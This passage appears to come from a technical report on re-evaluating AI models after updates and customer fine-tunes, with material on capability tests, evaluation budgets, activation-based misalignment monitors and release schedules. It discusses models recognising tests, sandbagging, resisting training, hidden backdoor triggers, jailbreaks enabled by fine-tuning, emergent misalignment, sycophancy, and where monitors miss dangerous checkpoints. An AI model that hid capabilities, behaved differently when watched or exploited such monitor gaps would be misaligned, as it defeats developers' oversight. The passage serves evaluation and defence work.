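Of the claims to re-test, the claim about what the model is inclined to do is the easiest to call into question and the hardest to re-establish. One transcript in which the model sabotages its user's work is enough to raise doubt, and a thousand clean transcripts may not remove it, because the model may have recognised the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In 43% of automated audit transcripts, readings of the model's internals suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

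These claims can also substitute for one another. If a model really can't help with a pathogen, a gap in the biology filter does little damage. A team should therefore first test whichever claim its safety argument for a given harm depends on. If a claim of inability fails, the team should immediately test the remaining safeguards more closely.

### Easy tests that can only rule things out

Cheap capability tests are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. A model that can't answer textbook questions about virology probably can't guide a novice through making a virus, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help with the laboratory work. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has.

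Failing an easy test is much stronger evidence about a dangerous capability than passing it. Suppose a team thinks, before testing, that there is a 5% chance an update has given its model a dangerous biology capability. With good elicitation, a model with that capability passes the easy test 98% of the time, and a model without it passes 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failed test cuts the 5% to about 0.2%. A pass raises it only to about 11%, which is a reason to run a harder test.

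If elicitation is poor and a capable model passes only 60% of the time, a failed test lowers the chance that the model is capable from 5% to 3.4%, which is hardly worth the cost. Sandbagging also weakens the test. If half of all capable models would fail on purpose, a failure lowers the chance only to 4.3%. Asking more questions in the same way doesn't help, because a model that is hiding its ability or needs a better prompt will do badly on those too.

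*Safety Cases* recommends checking for hidden ability by fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations of the proxy task. If the model still can't do the task, its low score is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. But the check can miss an ability, for instance if there are too few demonstrations or if the model would succeed by a different method from the one demonstrated. The paper also says an advanced model might resist the training. A more robust precaution is to keep a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the task. A model that fails even these is probably far from being able to do the dangerous version, so moderately better prompting is less likely to make it capable.

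A one-sided test also stops being useful once models pass it. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra a set of short, isolated challenges. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on simulated network attacks rose from 94% for Sol to 100% for Astra. Scores this high meant the challenges could rule out little about either model, and Sol's score left almost no room to show an improvement. OpenAI had reached the same point in August, when it announced that preliminary results for Astra were too strong to rule out the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, and learning more would require harder tests.

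### When no score may exceed the reference

A natural way to use cheap capability tests is to let an update inherit the reference model's safety case if it scores no higher on any of them. The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" test has this form, with a very important allowance for negligible error.

Because of noise, an update identical to the reference model has about an even chance of scoring above it on any one benchmark. Its chance of scoring no higher on any of ten independent benchmarks is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. Without a margin, the rule would therefore send almost every harmless update to a full re-evaluation.

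If the team sets each benchmark's margin so that an identical model exceeds it only 5% of the time, the chance of passing all ten benchmarks is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. About four in ten harmless updates would still fail. To pass 95% of harmless updates, the team needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% on each benchmark.

However, a wider margin misses more real gains. On a benchmark of 400 questions where the model gets about half right, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The margin is 5.8 points at the 5% level and 9.1 points at the 0.5% level. If a model's biology score had truly risen by nine points, the measured gain would exceed the wider margin about half the time.

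The two-stage retesting described earlier has a smaller downside than widening the margin. If the team keeps the 5% margin and escalates only when the same benchmark exceeds it twice, an identical model passes about 97.5% of the time, and a true nine-point gain triggers escalation about two-thirds of the time. Comparing the two versions question by question would narrow the margin further.

### What a hard test costs, and how fast its answer can change

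The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published an example of an expensive capability test. Zero Energy is a *cyber range*, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into without human help. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the designers modelled likely threats and had the network's security design reviewed.

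*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cyber range took five months to design, build and secure, while the runs cost little.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

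At the median cost, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000. If four engineers had built the range at $1,000 a day each, their five months would have cost about $420,000, roughly 200 times as much. So a developer that owns such a range can afford to rerun it on many checkpoints, but it may need a new one soon. The institute's chief executive wrote that his staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

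AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is evidence about what the models are able to do and offers little about whether safeguards would stop them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start, so the test may overstate what the model could do against a defended company. The result is still strong evidence against any claim that the model can't break into a hardened network. GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes and a model one generation later succeeded every time, so a developer relying on the earlier failures would have had no warning.

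After a model solves every run, a team can still use the range to track improvement if it records time and cost as well as success. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time and money.

These were successive releases, and a small update would usually change less. But *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that two checkpoints of a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, also got different results on the institute's older ranges. The earlier checkpoint completed a 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the later one in 6 of 10. These figures don't establish an improvement, because with only 10 attempts each, two checkpoints that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes about 26% of the time. The later checkpoint also solved an industrial-control range that no model had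 solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. When a release rests on the claim that a model can't do something, one genuine success is enough to reopen that claim, so this result needs no significance test.

### Where the next dollar should go

Neyman allocation sends responses to categories whose results are hard to predict, regardless of how much harm a failure would do. A team that wants to limit harm can instead spend its next dollar on the test with the largest value of

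*P* × *H* × Δ*D*

where *P* is the chance that the update has made the property worse, *H* is the harm if nobody notices, and Δ*D* is how much the dollar adds to the chance of noticing. The product of *P* and *H* can be called the stake.

A style property, such as keeping answers short, might have a 30% chance of change and a harm of 1. Its stake is then 0.3 (0.3 × 1). A biological safeguard with a 1% chance of change and a harm of 1,000 has a stake of 10 (0.01 × 1,000), about 33 times as much, even though it is 30 times less likely to have changed. Both numbers for the safeguard are guesses, and its stake changes in proportion to each.

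| Chance that the safeguard changed | Harm 100 | Harm 1,000 | Harm 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The safeguard has the larger stake in six of the nine cases. At a harm of 1,000, its stake is smaller than that of style only if the chance of change is below 0.03%. A team can't confirm a chance that low from its own history, because it would need about 10,000 updates without a broken safeguard. Twenty such updates would rule out only chances above 14%.

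The division of the budget depends on both the stakes and how quickly extra prompts lose value, since each adds less than the one before. Assume that a damaged style shows up in 10% of answers and a damaged safeguard in 2% of jailbreak attempts, that an undamaged model never shows either fault, and that every response costs ten cents. The first style prompt is worth 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.03, and the first jailbreak attempt 10 × 0.02, or 0.2, so the team should start with jailbreaks. After 94 attempts, the value of the next one has dropped to 0.03, and the team should then split its spending between the two.

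The guesses matter most to teams with the smallest budgets. With 500 responses, the best split is 435 jailbreak attempts and 65 style prompts. If the team lowers its guess about the safeguard from 1% to 0.01%, the best split becomes 398 and 102, a shift of only 37 responses. With 50 responses, the same change moves the best split from 50 and 0 to 20 and 30.

The order of testing also depends on price. If each jailbreak attempt were an agentic run at $1.84, the first dollar would be more useful spent on style, and the team should buy about ten style prompts before its first jailbreak run.

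The rule also explains why a team should usually run the cheap test before the expensive one. Suppose the cheap safeguard test catches 90% of broken safeguards and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. An alarm raises the chance that the safeguard is broken from 1% to about 15%, and its stake from 10 to 154. A pass lowers the stake to about 1. The ten outside experts in the earlier budget cost $75,000. If they would find 90% of broken safeguards regardless of the cheap test's result, hiring them without the cheap test costs about $8,300 per unit of expected harm avoided, compared with about $540 after an alarm and about $78,000 after a pass.

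To decide whether any of those prices is worth paying, the team has to put a dollar value on a unit of harm. It should write down that value and its guesses for *P* and *H* before the results come in.

### What this priority neglects

If the team gives one failure a large enough harm figure, tests for it can take up almost the whole budget. Rating a broken biological safeguard at 1 million instead of 1,000 cuts style's share of the 500 responses from 65 to 10. If dozens of ordinary behaviours had to share those ten, most would go untested. A company could then release an assistant whose biology filter works but which misinforms thousands of customers about their insurance.

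Neglecting ordinary behaviour can also undermine the search for catastrophic risks, because early signs of misalignment often appear there. A sweep consisting only of weapons requests would probably have missed the problem in Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model. A small rise in dishonesty may do little direct harm, but it casts doubt on the claim that the model is not inclined to deceive its developers, and a team should account for that when it sets *H*.

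The usual reply is to reserve a minimum number of responses for every other category. In a sweep of 5,000 responses, a team could set aside 1,000 for 40 ordinary categories, or 25 each. If the rate of bad answers in one category rose from zero to 10%, its 25 responses would have a 93% chance of including at least one. The test of the priority claims would be only slightly weaker. If the remaining 4,000 responses were all clean, the team could rule out failure rates above 0.075%, compared with 0.06% for 5,000 clean responses.

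This trade-off is worthwhile, but it protects only against large regressions. If bad answers rose from zero to 1%, the 25 responses would have only a 22% chance of including one. At a million conversations a day, that 1% would be 10,000 bad answers. *H* should therefore measure the total harm across all users until someone notices the fault, which means some ordinary behaviours will need far more testing than the minimum.

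## Screening large numbers of customer fine-tunes

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has to check thousands of new versions and usually knows little about how customers will use them. One customer may be building an insurance assistant and another a maths tutor, and both expect a working model within hours. At the price estimated earlier, fully re-evaluating 10,000 fine-tunes would cost about $2.1 billion. Even the $50 sweep would cost $500,000 and detect only large regressions. Providers therefore run automatic checks that cost very little per model and leave much of the other testing to the customer.

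### What the providers check

According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests every finished fine-tune in 13 categories of harmful or sensitive content, such as hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. No category specifically covers deception, sycophancy or unsafe use of tools, so a model that falsely claims to have run a test could pass OpenAI's screening.

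Microsoft checks both the training data and the fine-tuned model. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers models from the GPT-4 generation, describes a scan of the data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the model and blocks it if it gives harmful answers too often. Customers can't change the thresholds, and Microsoft stores only the verdict.

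Amazon's published terms give customers more responsibility. Under *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers are responsible for what they put into Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, and for what they generate with it. Amazon "may use" automated systems to detect abuse. It also suggests that customers add their own input filters and watch for changes in how people use their applications. Such monitoring can catch problems that no test anticipated, but only once people are using the model.

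OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models run until their base model shuts down, which is 14 January for GPT-4.1. Customers with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 have only weeks to move to another model and test it, unless they can arrange dedicated capacity. Microsoft (2026) was still adding fine-tuning features in April. Amazon's service also appears to be continuing, since AWS News Feed's *Security best practices to consider while fine tuning models in Amazon Bedrock* links to an April 2026 guide to reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock.

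Automatic blocking also affects innocent customers. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that the same dataset and settings had once produced a model that passed OpenAI's tests but now produced one that failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, customers complained that OpenAI rejected clean training files without a clear explanation.

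These are anecdotes, and chance alone would produce some cases like the first. Suppose a provider runs 100 prompts in each of 13 categories and blocks any model that fails more than five in one category. A model with a true failure rate of 1% in every category has a 0.7% chance of being blocked. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of being blocked rises to 18%, so a borderline model could easily pass one week and fail the next.

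### How harmless data weakens safeguards

Providers can't limit testing to suspicious customers, because ordinary data can also weaken a model's safeguards. In a well-known 2023 study, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data caused some loss of safety, even when the customer intended none. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they also undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with requests for malware and hate speech. Ten examples is still the minimum for an OpenAI fine-tuning job.

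Researchers later studied which harmless data weakens safety most. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which a model became less safe after fine-tuning on harmless examples chosen because they resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) applied a similar filter to harmless recordings, using three models and four datasets. The jailbreak success rate rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. This is the worst case because the data was chosen for its closeness to harmful material, so a typical customer's dataset should do much less damage.

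Cisco's *Fine tuning LLMs breaks their safety and security alignment* compared Llama-2-7B, an old open model, with three published versions specialised for fields such as biomedicine and finance. Cisco, which sells security products, reports that the fine-tuned versions were more than three times as susceptible to jailbreaks and over 22 times as likely to give a harmful response. Ratios like these can sound worse than they are when the original rate is low. For example, 22 times a rate of 0.1% is 2.2%.

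Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model give misaligned answers to ordinary questions, though it doesn't always. This is a separate fault from weaker refusals. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, trained four open models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and fresh copies on safe answers to the same questions. On unrelated questions, 7.4% to 26.4% of answers were misaligned after training on the dangerous advice, compared with at most 0.46% after training on the safe answers. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found broad misalignment after training on the highest-voted human answers to chemistry questions, though less than after training on the lowest-voted ones. A provider therefore can't assume a dataset is safe because its answers are good.

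Some customers also attack the service. They may disguise harmful training data so that each example looks harmless, which defeats a filter that reads examples one at a time. They may also train the model to misbehave only after a secret trigger, which an ordinary test of the finished model is unlikely to include. So a provider needs to look at the dataset as a whole, test the model and monitor its use.

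### Reading activations instead of answers

Generating and grading answers is the expensive part of a sweep. A cheaper check looks at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere proposed one such check in 2025, called *persona vectors*. To find the vector for a trait such as "evil", they have the model answer questions under instructions to be evil, then under instructions to be good. They average the activations for each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction:

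*d* = (*h*₊ − *h*₋) / ‖*h*₊ − *h*₋‖

where *h*₊ is the average activation with the trait and *h*₋ the average without it. The provider then runs the same neutral prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model and calculates

Δ*s* = (*h*_tuned − *h*_original) · *d*

Δ*s* measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model towards the trait. Real activations have thousands of components, but this example uses two. If the trait direction *d* is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation moves by (3, 4), then Δ*s* is 5, the full length of the movement, so the whole movement is towards the trait. A movement of (4, −3) is just as large, but its Δ*s* is zero.

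A provider can also use the training data to forecast a fine-tune's effect before paying for any training. It runs the customer's examples through the original model and checks whether the answers in them lie further along the "evil" direction than the model's own answers to the same prompts. However, Wang, Xu and colleagues found that such forecasts can be badly wrong.

Nghiem and colleagues tested how well activation changes identify dangerous fine-tunes. They used seven directions instead of one: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts, measured how far the activations moved along each direction, and used a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from those measurements. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its coherent answers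 to a standard set of questions were misaligned.

The monitor was calibrated on four datasets and tested on three others, using Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The last column of the table applies the measured error rates to a service where only 0.5% of fine-tunes are dangerous.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | Correct flags if 0.5% are dangerous |
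|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 20% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 2% |
| Size of activation change in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% | 16% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 2% |

In the experiment, 98% of the seven-trait monitor's flags were correct, because nearly half the checkpoints were dangerous. The persona vector was the researchers' own reconstruction of Anthropic's method. Using a different statistical model with the persona vector cut its false flags to 8.4% but raised its misses to 14.7%. Training loss, which measures how closely the model fits its training data, costs nothing extra to record but is a poor warning sign.

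The monitor also did well on the extreme-sports models, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 0.9% of safe ones. It was much less reliable when conditions differed from those of its calibration:

- After full fine-tuning (of all the weights) instead of low-rank adaptation, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints.
- On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed all of them. Recalibration on that model reduced this to 16.4%. On Phi-4, another model of that size, it missed none even without recalibration.
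- When training started from a model that was already misaligned, it failed to detect the problem, and recalibration didn't give a reliable monitor.

The last failure matters for any service that lets customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, as OpenAI's does. A provider could compare the resulting model with the original base model, but it would still need to test the monitor on models fine-tuned more than once.

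Other work also suggests the training method matters. In an experiment reported in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), low-rank adaptation on insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter model along a misaligned-persona direction, but full fine-tuning on the same data didn't. Nghiem and colleagues found that the two methods moved their smaller models in nearly the same direction, so the effect may depend on the model or the data. Until someone settles this, a provider that offers both methods should calibrate a monitor for each.

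### Predicting which questions will go wrong

In a study published in June 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran test questions through two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models *before* fine-tuning them and recorded how strongly each question's activations pointed along 150 random directions. They then fine-tuned the models on risky financial advice or insecure code, and a grader scored the answers to each question for harmlessness from 0 to 100. Finally, they fitted a regression to predict those scores from the earlier activations.

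The regression explained roughly 20 to 50% of the variation in scores between questions. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 for a forecast that gave every question the average score. It does help predict scores, but only weakly for any single question. The study covered only one model family and only low-rank adaptation.

The regression predicts which questions a fine-tuned model will answer badly, but it needs scores from that model first, so a provider can't use it to identify harmful fine-tunes in advance. The questions with worse answers also differed between datasets. A provider that has scored a few hundred questions on earlier fine-tunes of the same base model could still use the result to build a short test for the next one, combining the questions most likely to go wrong with some random questions.

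### Screening 10,000 fine-tunes in two stages

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tunes in a month, of which 50 are harmful. Its screen catches 90% of harmful models and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It flags 45 harmful models and 199 of the 9,950 harmless ones, so only about 18% of its 244 flags are correct. If the provider blocked every flagged model, it would block more than four harmless models for each harmful one.

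The 18% share of flags that are correct depends on how common harmful fine-tunes are, which the provider can only guess. If 500 of the 10,000 were harmful, the same screen would catch 450 of them and flag 190 harmless ones, so 70% of its flags would be correct.

A flag should therefore lead to a closer test. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes an automated agent that can read the training data, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and rate the risk. For example, it might ask both models about an odd pattern in the dataset. Suppose the closer test of each flagged model consists of 1,000 graded answers at ten cents each, 50 agentic audit runs at $1.84 each, and an hour of a reviewer's time at $125, for a total of $317. In the table, this test is assumed to catch 95% of the harmful models it examines and wrongly block 1% of the good ones.

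| Policy | Cost of closer tests | Harmful models blocked | Good models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every flagged model | None | 45 | 199 |
| Test flagged models closely | $77,000 | 43 | 2 |
| Test all 10,000 closely | $3.17 million | 47 or 48 | 100 |

Testing every model closely would stop about five more harmful ones, at a cost of roughly $650,000 for each additional one stopped, and block about 98 more good ones. Under the two-stage policy, 9,756 customers get their models without delay, and the reviewers have about 30 days of work a month. These figures assume that the closer test doesn't repeat the screen's mistakes. If both rely on the same activations, the closer test will probably also flag a good model that the screen flagged.

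The screen's price matters more than the closer test's because every model goes through the screen. A screen of 100 graded answers would cost $10 per model, or $100,000 in all, more than the closer tests would cost. Reading activations on 115 prompts requires neither generated answers nor a grader, so it should cost far less. However, the provider first has to calibrate the monitor. Nghiem and colleagues used 48 training runs for this and measured misalignment at 624 checkpoints.

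The screen probably misses some kinds of harmful model more often than others. Some of the five harmful models that pass may be only slightly over the limit, like the dangerous checkpoints that the monitor missed in the extreme-sports test, all of which had misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%. Others may have a fault that the calibration data didn't include. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data from calibration, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

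In the worst case, every harmful fine-tune that a screen misses comes from an attacker. If 45 customers caused harm by accident and five did so on purpose, a screen that caught every accident and no attacks would still have 90% sensitivity. Providers should therefore measure sensitivity separately for the two groups. A refusal-based monitor may also fail where an activation-based one appears to work, or the reverse. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that researchers can still tell from a model's activations whether a request is harmful after the model has become less likely to refuse it. A monitor that checked only whether activations still distinguish harmful requests would miss the weakened refusals.

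Attackers can also try again after a rejection, as they can with jailbreaks. The provider should therefore count each customer's rejections and examine more closely any model accepted after a series of them.

### Who has to test

In the European Union, most customers who fine-tune a model don't take on the duties of a model provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI Act guidelines says that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the new provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

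The one-third figure is only a rule of thumb. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Customers often don't know how much compute went into the original model, in which case they can use a fixed threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this as one-third of 10²³ operations, or one-third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk.

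An ordinary fine-tune uses far less compute than even the lower threshold. Suppose the insurer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on three passes over its 5,000 answers, each 500 tokens long, for a total of 7.5 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 7.5 million, or 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lower threshold is about 7,400 times higher.

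Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any fine-tuning by the original developer, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however little compute it uses. The developer's existing duties therefore cover the insurance assistant if the developer trains it as its own product. If the insurer modifies the model instead, the insurer will rarely become a provider.

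Contracts and service documents fill part of this gap. Amazon makes customers responsible for their generated content, while OpenAI tells them to run their own evaluations even if a model passes all 13 safety categories. This division makes sense in one respect, because only the insurer knows that a wrong answer about burst pipes matters. But the insurer can't inspect a hosted model's activations, and it may have no one who knows how to test for deception. Each side could reasonably assume the other is checking for it.

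OpenAI suggests setting aside part of the training dataset and comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model on those examples. This doesn't close that gap, because the examples cover only insurance. The insurer should also run a broad sweep on both versions while the provider still offers the base model. With 500 answers from each, the sweep costs $100.

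## Scheduling sweeps over many updates and testing the sweep itself

A company that changes its assistant every two weeks has to decide 26 times a year what to test. With a standing schedule, it doesn't have to argue about this each time. It also has to find out how often its sweeps miss problems, because a passing result looks the same whether the update is good or bad.

### A schedule in tiers

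The cheapest tests can run on every checkpoint and the most expensive only a few times a year. In this schedule, every tier compares the new version with the reference model.

| When | Tests | If a result crosses its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint | Probe set, and automated tests of the catastrophic-risk claims | Engineers look for the cause before training further |
| Every release candidate | Sweep with fixed and fresh prompts, replayed conversations, and hands-on use by experienced testers | Retest, then escalate or delay |
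| Every quarter | Full re-evaluation | Repair, restrict or roll back the live version |
| Continuously after release | Graded sample of live traffic, a short test of each type of server, and users' complaints | Stop the rollout or roll back |

Running the $384 probe set described earlier on ten checkpoints for each of 26 updates a year costs about $100,000. A legal duty or a company's own safety policy may require a full re-evaluation before the quarterly date.

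The schedule should also cover changes outside the model. Zhou recommends rerunning a regression suite automatically after a change to the model or provider, the prompt templates, the method that ranks retrieved documents, or a large part of the documents themselves. An insurer that loads next year's policy terms into its assistant has therefore made an update, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

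The team should decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm. If each sweep has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, 26 sweeps a year will produce an average of 1.3 false alarms. Running a full re-evaluation after each one, at $500,000 apiece, would waste about $650,000 a year. The retest on fresh prompts described earlier costs only a few hundred dollars per category, so the team should run that first and move to a full re-evaluation only if the decline recurs.

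The team should delay the release if the decline affects a catastrophic-risk claim or if the retest is still running on the planned date. If a regression is discovered after release, the team can roll back, returning users to an earlier version. Rollback is quick only if the team has kept the old version ready to serve, and it may be a bad idea if the update also closed a security hole. In that case, switching off one tool or changing the system prompt can limit the damage while engineers prepare a fix.

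### Small losses that add up

Comparing each update with a fixed reference model prevents the slow drift described earlier. If a company instead lets each version score up to one percentage point below its predecessor, the share of acceptable Spanish answers can fall from 95% to 83% over 12 monthly updates without any update breaking the rule.

Comparison with the reference model also makes slow drift easier to detect. Suppose bad answers in one category start at 1% and rise by 0.2 percentage points with each update, reaching 3.4% after 12. At ten cents an answer, a sweep costing $20,000 buys 5,000 answers in each of 40 categories. With the alarm threshold corrected for 40 categories, comparing each version with its predecessor has only about a 7% chance of flagging this category at any of the 12 updates. Comparing with the reference model has an 81% chance of flagging it at the fifth update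 and a 94% chance at the sixth.

However, the reference model changes each time a newer version passes a full re-evaluation. With four full rounds a year and a one-point allowance, scores could still fall four points a year. The company can prevent this by also setting a floor, such as 93% for Spanish, that doesn't change with the reference.

OpenAI's models went through a slow, mostly comic drift of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. No sudden drop in an evaluation pointed to a particular change. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that a larger rise after GPT-5.4 led to the investigation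 that found the source.

The habit came from a reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favour creature metaphors. Later training spread it to other modes. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the other modes combined. A sweep that treated each personality as a stratum would have had a much better chance of exposing the pattern early. So would a program that counted which words had become more common than in the reference model's saved answers, which would take almost no compute.

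### Fixed prompts and fresh ones

Rerunning the same prompts on every version makes comparisons precise and reduces compute, because the reference model's answers are already on file. Hossain and colleagues store their test set with a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any alteration. But if an update damages something the fixed set doesn't test, the damage will go undetected until the next full re-evaluation.

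Drawing fresh prompts for each sweep gives the team a new chance to catch a regression that earlier sweeps missed. If each independent sample has a 40% chance of catching it, four in a row will all miss it with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The team would therefore find it within four sweeps about 87% of the time. With an update and a sweep every two weeks, and the first of the four sweeps run before release, a regression found within those four would be live for at most six weeks.

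The calculation depends on the samples being independent. An average detection rate of 40% could mean that each sweep has a 40% chance of finding any given regression. It could also mean that the team's pool of prompts always exposes 40% of regressions and never exposes the rest, in which case four sweeps find no more than one does. For example, a team that draws new prompts only from a pool of English chat will never find a fault in Thai tool use. The team should therefore sometimes change where its prompts come from, such as by adding last month's traffic, another team's prompts or a new automated auditor. It can't easily target the prompts most likely to break, because no universal signal predicts which ones will regress (*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, 2026).

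Fresh prompts cost twice as much as fixed ones because the reference model has to answer them too. A team that splits a $20,000 sweep budget equally between the two gets 2,500 fixed prompts and 1,250 fresh ones per category, instead of 5,000 fixed ones. This split is reasonable for a company that updates its model often. A company that updates twice a year has few later sweeps in which fresh prompts could catch problems that earlier ones missed, so it might do better to spend the money on a larger sample each time.

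### A year's budget

The following illustrative figures assume 26 updates a year, $20,000 per sweep and $500,000 per full re-evaluation. The full re-evaluation figure is more than twice the $213,400 in the earlier budget and allows for new test material and longer agentic runs. The last column applies to a regression that only the full set can detect.

| Plan | Yearly cost | Longest time live |
|---|---|---|
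| Full re-evaluation of every update | $13 million | Never released, but every update waits about four weeks |
| Sweeps and eight full rounds | $4.52 million | 8 to 9 weeks |
| Sweeps, four full rounds and three escalations | $4.02 million | About 15 weeks, less if an escalation happens to find it |
| Sweeps and four full rounds | $2.52 million | About 15 weeks |
| Sweeps alone | $520,000 | No limit |

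With quarterly rounds, which start 13 weeks apart, a regression can stay live for up to 15 weeks. In the worst case, it arrives with the first update after the version under test, two weeks into the quarter. The next round starts 11 weeks later and takes four weeks to finish. When that round finds the regression, any of six or seven updates could have caused it. If the team has kept every version, it can identify the right one in at most three runs by rerunning the failed test on the middle one and halving the range each time.

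A regression that the sweep can detect usually stays live for less time. If each sweep has an independent 40% chance of catching it, a regression that the pre-release sweep misses stays live for about five weeks on average.

Full testing of every update costs $10.48 million more than sweeps with four full rounds. Suppose the cheaper plan lets through two serious regressions a year, and each is live for 15 weeks. Full testing would then prevent 30 weeks of exposure at about $350,000 a week. That may be a fair price when the regression is a broken safeguard against bioweapons, but few companies would pay it to prevent overly long answers. A company could instead add just the expert tests for biology and cyberattacks to the other 22 updates. If those tests make up $100,000 of the cost of the full set, this would add $2.2 million to the cheaper plan, for a total of $4.72 million.

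The three escalations add $1.5 million only if the team keeps all four scheduled rounds. An escalation that runs the complete set can replace that quarter's round, and the next round can follow 13 weeks later.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

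The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

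OpenAI had four kinds of check. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Safety tests could block a release, but they concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Experienced staff also tried the model themselves, and some said it "felt" slightly off.

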